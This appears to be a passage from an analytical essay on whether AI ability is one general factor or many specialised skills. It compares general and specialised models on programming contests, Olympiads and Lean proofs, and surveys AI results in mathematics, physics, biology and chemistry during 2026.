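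Language models fit this account quite well. They learn from overlapping collections of internet text, as Krakauer points out, and when developers add more text, they add examples of thousands of skills at once. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the units that models used for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks of the same kind used overlapping units, while tasks of different kinds used distinct ones. If training improves all these units together, scores on different kinds of task will rise together even though the tasks use different units.

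### One ability or many simultaneous improvements?

Companies might also produce the general factor by working on many abilities at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them and companies can afford to provide them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. In the contingent world, the general factor would mostly measure how much money and effort had gone into each model.

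Epoch AI found one large component in its own data, which accounted for about half of the variance, and a much weaker second one. Anthropic's Claude models were at the end of the second component associated with strong results on agent tasks and weaker results on vision and mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and the benefits hadn't fully carried over to advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It also notes that companies are paying for training data in particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if one kind of training improved everything.

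Those results date from 2025. If later Claude models did better at advanced mathematics, that alone wouldn't show whether abilities rise and fall together, because Anthropic might have trained the models specifically on mathematics, or general improvements might have improved their mathematics too.

Epoch AI suggests giving models an unusual test that nobody has prepared them for and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. This is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people. The tests require a model to complete a grid of patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens without wasting moves, and sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Ten models took versions in text and in images.

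The models' average score across the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But scores on the image version of the pattern grids had a correlation of only 0.09 with ordinary benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result doesn't establish that the ability is separate.

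People got about 81% of the picture grids right but only 43% of the text versions, while the models generally did better with text. In the box search, people had trouble remembering where they had looked, while the models often failed to use the full record they had of their moves. GPT-5's score on image versions of the task rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same boxes, so at least some of the weakness was in reading pictures rather than in planning a search. This kind of weakness is easy to miss if most of the tests are in text.

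### Why no specialists appear in the tables

The general factor describes differences among the models in the table, which the researchers chose partly for their breadth. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only models with scores on at least 15 benchmarks, and Epoch AI required at least eight. AlphaFold can't answer questions about law or write a program, so it can't qualify. These rules are sensible for comparing general models, but they exclude the systems that would be the strongest evidence against a link between scientific ability and other abilities.

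Adding one specialist can change the result a great deal. Suppose 20 general models take a chemistry test and a law test, and their scores correlate at 0.9. The first principal component then accounts for 95% of the variance. If we add a chemistry system that scores two standard deviations above the average in chemistry and two below it in law, the correlation across all 21 systems falls to about 0.6 and the first component's share falls to 80%, even though the scores of the 20 general models still correlate at 0.9.

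So the high percentages reflect how companies have built language models. They train each model on a very broad collection of text, make later models larger, and work to raise scores in many subjects, partly because customers and competitors look at those scores. Among models built this way, one that is better at science should also be better at most other things. For example, a company that wanted a strong chemistry model with little ability in law would probably not get one just by making its next general model larger.

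The percentages can't show what would happen if models were trained differently. In a town where the richest restaurants hire the best cooks for every course, the quality of the soup will predict the quality of the dessert, but a shop that sells only cakes could still be excellent. A more direct test would be to remove other subjects from the training data while keeping model size and the amount of chemistry data the same. If chemistry scores stayed high, the general factor would have been a product of how the models were trained. If they fell sharply, the link between abilities would be a real obstacle to narrow scientific ability, at least for networks trained by gradient descent.

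## Do specialised language models beat general ones?

Developers have sometimes trained a language model for one subject and compared it with a general model on the same problems. This is a looser test than removing every other subject from the training data, because nearly all the specialised models began as general ones. But these comparisons show how much specialising adds and how long the advantage lasts.

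### Programming contests

OpenAI made one such comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). To enter the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, the company further trained its general reasoning model o1 on hard programming problems. It added a contest strategy that its researchers had designed, and called the result o1-ioi.

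The strategy divided each contest problem into its scored parts, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each part. The system ran these programs on test inputs the model had also written, and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. Correct programs should all agree, while wrong ones often fail in different ways. A scoring formula tuned on earlier contests then ranked the groups, and the system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

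OpenAI also ran its models through simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that gives programmers ratings much like those in chess.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 | 11 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 | 98 |
| o3, an early version | 2724 | 99.8 |

The extra training added 134 points to o1's rating, and the hand-built strategy added another 407. But o3, OpenAI's next general model, scored 510 points higher than the complete system without a hand-built strategy. If the ratings work as they do in chess, o3 would beat that system about 95% of the time.

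At the IOI itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the field. On the same problems, o3 later scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. When OpenAI lifted the limit on submissions, o1-ioi scored 362.14, so it had written good enough programs but had often failed to select them for submission. During training, o3 had developed its own way of checking its work. It wrote a slow, simple program that was easy to get right, then compared that program's outputs with those of the fast program it was going to submit.

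Both systems had broad pretraining and a lot of practice at programming, so this was not a comparison between a narrow network and a broad one. OpenAI also used far more computing power to train o3 than o1. Specialising o1 added 541 points, while replacing it with o3, a newer general model, added 1,051.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

In 2024, DeepMind entered two specialised systems in the International Mathematical Olympiad (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's method of learning from its own successes. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 worked on geometry problems, using a language model to propose new points and lines and a conventional program to deduce what followed from them.

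The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

A year later, an advanced version of DeepMind's general model Gemini scored 35 points. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35, according to Dawn (2025). OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said it "isn't an IMO-specific model" but a reasoning model that used new general-purpose techniques.

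The Gemini system was less general than it might appear. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that DeepMind gave it extra reinforcement learning that drew on theorem-proving data. DeepMind also gave it a collection of good solutions to consult and some hints about Olympiad problems. The 2024 and 2025 Olympiads also had different problems. DeepMind had tried a natural-language version of Gemini on the 2024 problems, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but it published no score and said only that the results were promising.

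Specialised systems had also improved. Seed-Prover, which ByteDance trained to write proofs in Lean, proved five of the six 2025 problems, as many as the general models solved. By 2026 Olympiad scores no longer separated the two approaches. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports full marks for models from Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu. In an investor's own test, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math also solved every problem. Of these four companies, only Axiom specialises in mathematics.

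### Proofs in Lean

Specialised models should have an advantage in Lean, because people have written far less Lean than ordinary mathematics and a small mistake in the code makes a proof fail. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that a few years earlier, general models could write so little Lean that they often needed special training.

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of model on 60 Olympiad-style problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, solved only seven when it had to write a whole proof in one go, even with 128 attempts at each problem. Giving it a correct proof in ordinary language to translate into Lean hardly helped, so its main difficulty was with Lean rather than with the mathematics. But Goedel-Prover-V2, a model with 32 billion weights trained specially for Lean, solved only three.

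The researchers then gave each model a single attempt at the 30 easier problems, with up to 20 chances to revise it after reading Lean's error messages. Gemini's success rate rose from 20% to 36.6%, even though it had far fewer attempts than before, while Goedel-Prover's fell from 10% to 6.6%. To use an error message, a model has to understand what went wrong, remember what it has tried and change its plan. Training on finished proofs may not teach these skills. The result fits Yudkowsky's view that research draws on general abilities, although he expected proofs to need them less than other scientific work. But Gemini is also a much more expensive model, so we can't attribute the whole difference to its breadth.

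LEAP is software that gets Gemini to sketch a proof, divide it into smaller statements and reuse any it has already proved. With this help, Gemini solved 42 of the 60 problems. Aristotle, a system with specialised proving components that had reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, solved 29. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, to Lean and some search tools, and this system solved 36. None of the three did well at geometry, where LEAP solved only 2 of 14 problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, but it used a formal language designed for geometry, whereas Lean is poorly suited to the subject.

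Gemini went from 7 problems to 42 with no further training, but it used software that people had designed for proving theorems, so the specialisation may only have moved from the weights into the software. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, tested this with a much simpler program. It lets a model edit a proof, read Lean's feedback, search the library of known results and keep trying, without prescribing how to divide up the problem. On 672 problems from past Putnam competitions, DeepSeek's general model V4 Flash proved 598 this way, at about $1.08 each. A more elaborate system using the same model had proved 597, at about $1.47 each, using four attempts per problem and starting from proofs in ordinary language.

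A newer version of the DeepSeek model did better still. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave it no special training and proved 670 of the 672 problems (99.7%), at an average cost of 17 cents each. The paper lists 86.5% for Seed-Prover 1.5 and 87.5% for Leanstral 1.5, two of the strongest models trained for Lean. But Eureka had no time limit and could restart after a failure, and it proved only 85.7% on its first attempt. DeepSeek may also have included plenty of Lean in the model's original training, which would have given it some of the same preparation as a specialised model.

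AlphaProof is better evidence for specialists, because a very small version of it proved 50 of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) explains that this version had only 3 billion weights and ran without its usual practice on variations of each problem. Moalla and colleagues found that V4 Flash could match its score for an estimated cost of less than 30 cents a problem, and that the best general model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, could prove 78.

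Specialists can also assist general models. In *AIProver* (2026), a general programming agent planned how to turn research mathematics into Lean and passed the detailed work to a model trained for it. This raised Claude Code's success rate from 41.9% to 79.8%, and that of OpenAI's Codex from 34.1% to 62.4%. Some of the gain came from better tools and software, since adding Numina's software to Claude Code raised its rate to 72.5%. The specialist then added another 7.3 points and lowered the cost by about a quarter.

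The evidence is mixed on whether specialised models are useful as assistants to general ones. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, another combined system, in which Gemini agents hand parts of a problem to AlphaProof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that a basic agent without AlphaProof matched the full system's results on open Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones. Moalla and colleagues ran the same general model with their own simple software on five of these Erdős problems and got better results for the money than the combined system did.

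### Small models that match large ones

Some small models do as well in mathematics as general models hundreds of times their size. VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese social media company Weibo released in November 2025, has 1.5 billion weights. It scored 74.4% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. DeepSeek's R1, a general reasoning model released ten months earlier, has 671 billion weights and scored 70.0%.

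The order was reversed on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. R1 scored 71.5% and VibeThinker 46.7%, where guessing would give 25%. We would expect this uneven profile from a narrow system. A likely reason is that contest problems require long reasoning from a modest number of facts, while science questions require many facts, which take many weights to store.

But VibeThinker began as a general language model. Alibaba trained that model further on mathematical text, some of it written by larger models, and Weibo then trained the resulting mathematics model to make VibeThinker. Weibo put the cost of its own training at about $7,800, which excludes what Alibaba had already spent. VibeThinker therefore shows that a small network can hold a great deal of mathematical skill, but not that training on mathematics alone would produce that skill.

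Ether0, a chemistry model released by the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse in 2025, is a similar case. FutureHouse used reinforcement learning to train a general model with 24 billion weights on about 640,000 chemistry problems. Ether0 beat both the leading general models of the time and human chemists at designing molecules to meet a given requirement. It also learned from less data than conventional models trained for a single chemical task, which suggests that its broad pretraining helped. The results show that specialising helped in 2025, but it may not help now because general models have improved a great deal since then.

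### Does training on mathematics improve anything else?

If a model's mathematics uses reasoning that works elsewhere, more practice at mathematics should improve its other abilities. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked for this kind of transfer in more than 20 models. They used tests of mathematics, tests of other reasoning such as programming and planning, and tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Their measure of transfer was

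*TI* = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% and its other scores by 10%, *TI* is 20. A negative value means the other scores fell as the mathematics scores rose.

Many of the models transferred little, and some had negative values. Training method was the best predictor. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently did better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers word by word. But the models also differed in size and data, so Huan and colleagues trained two versions of the same model on the same mathematics problems, one with each method.

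Both versions started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model with 14 billion weights. One learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, including its long reasoning. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives their average scores, in per cent.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
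| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Both versions improved at mathematics by a similar amount, but supervised fine-tuning more than halved the average score on tests that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. It makes some of the model's own answers more likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate another model's way of writing. Their measurements of the two versions' outputs support this.

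However, the averages exaggerate the transfer. About two thirds of the improvement in other reasoning comes from one planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7% and the reinforcement learning version scored 65.4%. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer questions in a set form, which a base model has not yet learned to do. The averages may also exaggerate the damage. The fine-tuned version scored 2.3% on a test that normally asks for a yes or a no. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected way rather than lost its knowledge.

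Some of the transfer looks real. On GPQA, the reinforcement learning version rose from 42.6% to 57.7% without training on any science problems, and its programming score rose from 29.7% to 40.6%. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train a broad model on mathematics without changing its other abilities. But the original model's pretraining data already included a lot of science, and the mathematics training may mainly have improved its ability to reason with that knowledge. A network trained without any scientific text would not have that knowledge to use.

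Later work supports part of this finding and disputes another part. In 2025, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that models forgot less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even when both methods taught the new task equally well. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training moved the model's outputs from the original ones. The same year, Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues argued that supervised fine-tuning looked worse than it was because its training examples all used the same form of instructions. With more varied instructions and worked reasoning, it could generalise as well as reinforcement learning on the two puzzle games they studied. How narrow a model becomes may therefore depend on how its training examples are written as well as on their subject.

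### Why do general models win?

General models may win because breadth helps a model learn mathematics, as Gemini's use of error messages suggests. They may also win because companies spend far more on them. Or specialists may be better when new, but too expensive to keep rebuilding when one general product can serve everyone. Only the first explanation would make narrow scientific ability harder to produce.

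To separate the effect of breadth from that of computing power, researchers would have to control the amount of training. Suppose a specialised model is trained with 100 units of computing power, all on mathematics, while a general model of the same size is trained with 30 units on mathematics and 70 on everything else. If the general model is still better at mathematics, breadth must have helped. If it is better only when its total rises to 1,000 units, 300 of them on mathematics, the extra computing power is enough to explain the result. Most comparisons between general models and specialised provers are of this second type, with unequal and often unpublished amounts of computing power.

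The transfer experiments don't settle the question either, because they test whether training on mathematics improves other abilities, while the argument about breadth requires that training on other subjects improve mathematical ability. The parity experiments did test whether a skill needs training on other tasks, but only in an artificial setting where those tasks were parts of the skill.

AlphaGeometry 2 comes closer to a fair test of whether broad training helps. DeepMind trained its language model from random weights on computer-generated geometry problems. The team also tried starting from models that had already learned mathematics from ordinary text, and these did about as well as those trained from scratch. But Olympiad geometry is unusually favourable to narrow training, because a computer can generate as many examples as the network needs and another program carries out the deductions.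 A general starting point did seem to help with ether0, where examples were harder to get.

A prover that uses a general model is easier to keep up to date than a specialised one. Liu and colleagues list as an advantage of Numina-Lean-Agent that they can improve it by replacing the underlying model, with no training of their own. Moalla and colleagues replaced the model in their simple program. To prove 66 of the 100 settled conjectures, they needed a spending limit of $25 a problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less than $9 with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers of a specialised prover have to repeat their training to get the same benefit from a new model.

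If upkeep is the main reason, specialising the newest general model should still improve it, even if few companies think the gain is worth the money. Specialisation did bring gains with o1-ioi and with the specialist that AIProver added to Claude Code. But these gains came on top of broad pretraining, so they don't show how good a model could become at mathematics without learning much else.

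## How good is AI at mathematics and science compared with people?

In 2026, AI models solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades or centuries. Nearly all of these models were trained broadly, so their results don't show how far narrow training could go. But we can use the results to compare AI with human researchers in several kinds of work, and to check what Ngo and Yudkowsky expected in 2021.

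### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function,

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

where *s* is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum is finite only when the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to other values. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that wherever the extended function equals zero, apart from some zeros that are easy to find, the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most about √*x*, ignoring a small factor. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the estimate would be wrong by no more than about 10¹².

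Before the successful proof, an Anthropic employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed but improved a related result, as Anthropic described in August 2026. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros have the right real part, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Even 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would not change the percentage.

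Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the full proof on November 20. He worked with internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), so the AI was again general and unreleased. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that he had guided Claude through months of repeated work. It is unclear how many of the ideas came from Claude. Alpöge said only that he discovered the proof "working with Claude" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

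He released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, because versions written for people ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

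Nobody yet understands the whole argument. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page working guide to it, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen smaller claims that it does not prove. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of it, so breadth of knowledge may have been one of Claude's main advantages.

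On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a human attempt, a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Mathematicians were still working through the draft a few days later, so it is too early to say whether Masullo can repair it.

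### Hundreds of results from single prompts

OpenAI's work needed much less human guidance. On October 6, the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), an unreleased internal model produced almost all the results, using one agent and one prompt for each. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that a typical result took about three hours of computing and cost between $100 and $1,000.

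The most important result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, was an exception to OpenAI's usual procedure and probably took far more computing. Mathematicians already knew that the zeros in question have real parts between 0 and 1, but they could rule out only a thin, narrowing sliver of that strip. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The error in the estimated number of primes below *x* is therefore at most about *x*^(7/8), or 10²¹ when *x* is 10²⁴. That is a billion times larger than the full Riemann hypothesis allows, but according to Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

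Experts have worked through this proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it introduces no new concepts and relies partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". People had therefore developed much of what the proof uses, and the model found a way to connect it that they had missed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Terence Tao saying in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The quasi-Riemann proof fits the second possibility.

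Another proof in the release deals with equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can always decide whether an equation of this general kind has a solution in whole numbers. They had not settled the same question for fractions, because they could not find a suitable way to pick out the whole numbers from the fractions. The model proved, without finding such a way, that no algorithm exists for fractions either. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release.

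Several mathematicians were struck by how widely the model applied known methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The model had used it to solve two seemingly unrelated problems, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". The model could try tricks from the whole literature on every problem, while a person usually knows only a few very well.

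The model still failed on most problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave it about 4,000. It made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%, and fully solved 63% of those, or about 6% of the total. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Of the results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Even so, a mathematician who solved 6% of the major open problems in every field would be by far the most productive in history.

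### A conjecture about quantum computers

In early November, a third result showed that a computer-checked proof of a major conjecture can also be one that people understand. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture says, roughly, that quantum computers need structured problems to achieve their largest speedups. If a quantum algorithm reads its input *T* times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial *f* in the input bits, of degree *d* no greater than 2*T*. Suppose this probability varies across random inputs, with variance *ε*. The conjecture says that at least one bit must then have an influence of at least

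(*ε*/*d*)ᶜ

for some constant *c*, where a bit's influence measures how much *f* changes, on average, when that bit flips.

An ordinary computer can exploit this by reading the most influential bit, substituting its value into *f*, and repeating the process on what remains. Once *f* hardly varies, the computer can stop and use the function's average value. This takes more reads than the quantum algorithm, but not exponentially more. For yes-or-no questions, the method therefore works on most random inputs, though a quantum computer can still have a huge advantage on special ones.

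The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that a startup, Physical Superintelligence, found a proof of a conjecture about quantum speedups on the third day of a run. Its research system was specialised, but it used a non-public model from Anthropic. People had formulated the conjecture and built the system. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it, and that it also has a Lean certificate.

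### Is AI now better than mathematicians?

AI compares well with people at solving open problems. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The recent pace equals 64 a year, 16 times the old record. Some of the 32 involved a lot of human help, as the Riemann hypothesis did, so the count measures what people and AI can do together as well as what AI can do alone.

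AI does not rely on counterexamples any more than mathematicians do. According to djbinder, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's release, the share was 21%. This comparison matters because computers are good at searching for counterexamples, which may require less insight than a general proof. For example, one AI result disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a system of polynomials can be run backwards. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who said this was exactly what he would expect AI to be able to do, because there are too many polynomials for people to check but not for machines.

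Counting solved problems leaves out other parts of a mathematician's work, such as inventing a definition that opens a new field or deciding which questions deserve attention. People had posed all the problems on djbinder's list. People will also have to extract the useful ideas from the new proofs, unless they leave that to AI. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected mathematicians who understood their ideas to find some.

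### Research tasks inside an AI company

AI research is harder to score than mathematics because much of it consists of small jobs in a large, changing body of software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

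A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from November, estimates how often coding agents finished their tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

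The success rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, but 25% for writing the software that runs finished models for users.

These rates are too low for agents to carry out long projects alone. If a project consisted of ten independent tasks and an agent had a 46% chance of completing each, it would complete all ten about once in 2,400 attempts (0.46¹⁰). At 79% per task, it would succeed about 9% of the time. A researcher can step in when an agent gets stuck, so agents can be very useful long before they can work alone.

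The figures depend on which tasks researchers choose to give agents. Researchers probably hold back some tasks they expect an agent to get wrong, so the success rate across all research tasks may be lower. But researchers are also likely to give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. If so, the rise since March understates the improvement.

This help is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, equal to a salary of about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but it would probably not use AI on this scale unless it thought the agents made its researchers much more productive.

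### Physics, biology and chemistry

AI has made a similar contribution in theoretical physics, the natural science closest to mathematics. In February 2026, Alfredo Guevara, Andrew Strominger and colleagues published a formula for the scattering of gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, in a case that physicists had generally assumed could not occur. They had worked out the simplest examples by hand and obtained very long expressions. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these and guessed a formula for any number of particles. Another version of GPT-5.2 then proved it in about 12 hours. The physicists chose the problem, supplied the examples and checked the proof.

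In biology, AI has been more reliable at analysing data than at interpreting it. Edison Scientific's Kosmos system, released in late 2025, spends up to 12 hours reading papers and analysing a scientist's dataset. Scientists who checked a sample of statements from its reports judged about 79% accurate. The figure was about 86% for statements based on data analysis and 82% for those based on published papers, but only 58% for those that combined findings into a broader interpretation. A reader would therefore have to check nearly every interpretation, which is often the most important part of a paper.

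AI systems can also suggest hypotheses worth testing. In 2025, FutureHouse used Robin, a group of agents based on general language models, to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells behind the retina to clear away debris and listed drugs that might do so. People tested the drugs on cells in a dish. Robin analysed the results, suggested a follow-up experiment and proposed more drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. Ripasudil worked well in the cells, but only a clinical trial can show whether it helps patients with macular degeneration.

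The best chemistry example is MOSAIC, which a Yale group led by Victor Batista and Timothy Newhouse described in January 2026. It consists of 2,498 versions of a small Llama model, each trained further to specialize in a different cluster of chemical reactions. Given a molecule to make, MOSAIC finds the most relevant version, which writes a procedure. Chemists followed these procedures to make more than 35 new compounds, with an overall success rate of 71%. MOSAIC does a skilled part of a chemist's job, but it was built from a broadly trained model, and the chemists decided what to make and did the laboratory work.

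A general model has also run experiments with little human involvement. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein with cell extracts instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to choose the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost by 40% compared with the best published method. People chose the goal, handled the supplies and improved some of the procedures.

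That result beat the best human work on a clear measure, but adjusting a recipe to improve a number is only one part of experimental science. GPT-5 did not design an experiment to decide between two theories. Some of its advantage also came from the robots, which let it test far more mixtures than a person could have prepared by hand.

All these systems used models from before the spring of 2026, which were much weaker than the models that produced the autumn's proofs. Newer models would probably be better at analysis and at forming hypotheses, but they could not shorten a clinical trial or make cells grow faster.

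### Why has AI gone further in mathematics?

One explanation is that AI does best where its answers are easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Checkable answers make reinforcement learning easier and let people keep a model's successes and throw away its failures.

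OpenAI's October release shows how valuable this selection can be. The model made progress on about one problem in eleven. If each attempt cost between $100 and $1,000, each useful result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including the failures. If one in eleven of a model's ideas for new drugs were right, and testing each idea cost $1 million, each success would cost $11 million. A model could therefore be equally good at both tasks and still seem far better at mathematics.

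Even in mathematics, a computer can certify a theorem without certifying the explanation that people read, so the explanation remains an open-ended task. Torres describes a paper on another of OpenAI's results, about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof released with it.

Another explanation is that skill depends on access to real problems and to feedback from working on them. The statement of a mathematical problem usually contains all the information a solver needs, and the relevant methods are in published papers. A biologist also knows things that are often not written down, such as which cell line has been behaving oddly and which published results other laboratories have failed to repeat. A model that never works in a laboratory has little chance to learn these things,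 however well it reasons.

The two explanations predict different things about OpenAI's research tasks. A computer can do a fairly good job of testing the software that runs finished models, by measuring its speed and checking that the models' answers haven't changed. If being easy to check were all that mattered, agents should be good at writing this software, but they succeeded only 25% of the time. The access explanation fits this result, because the software depends heavily on a company's own code and hardware, whereas an agent monitoring a training run can see most of the relevant measurements. But the tasks may also differ in how much skill they require, so the comparison is only suggestive.

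The GPT-5 experiment supports both explanations, because the robots gave the model direct access to a real problem and the cost of the protein was a score that was easy to calculate. To test which matters more, researchers could give a model the same access but a goal that is hard to score, such as finding out why one mixture works better than another. If the model did well, access would seem to matter more than easy checking.

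Both explanations suggest that AI could improve quickly in experimental science as companies build more robotic laboratories and collect more records of how research is done. The gap between mathematics and the other sciences in 2026 may therefore be due to what companies have built so far, rather than to a lasting limit on what these models can learn.

### The 2021 forecasts

Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before the end of the world, and AI has now helped prove it. He had imagined that a shallow system might manage such proofs, but this one came from a general language model and an expert. This may be why it alarmed him, since a proof by a narrow theorem-prover would have been a much weaker warning. Williams quotes him calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

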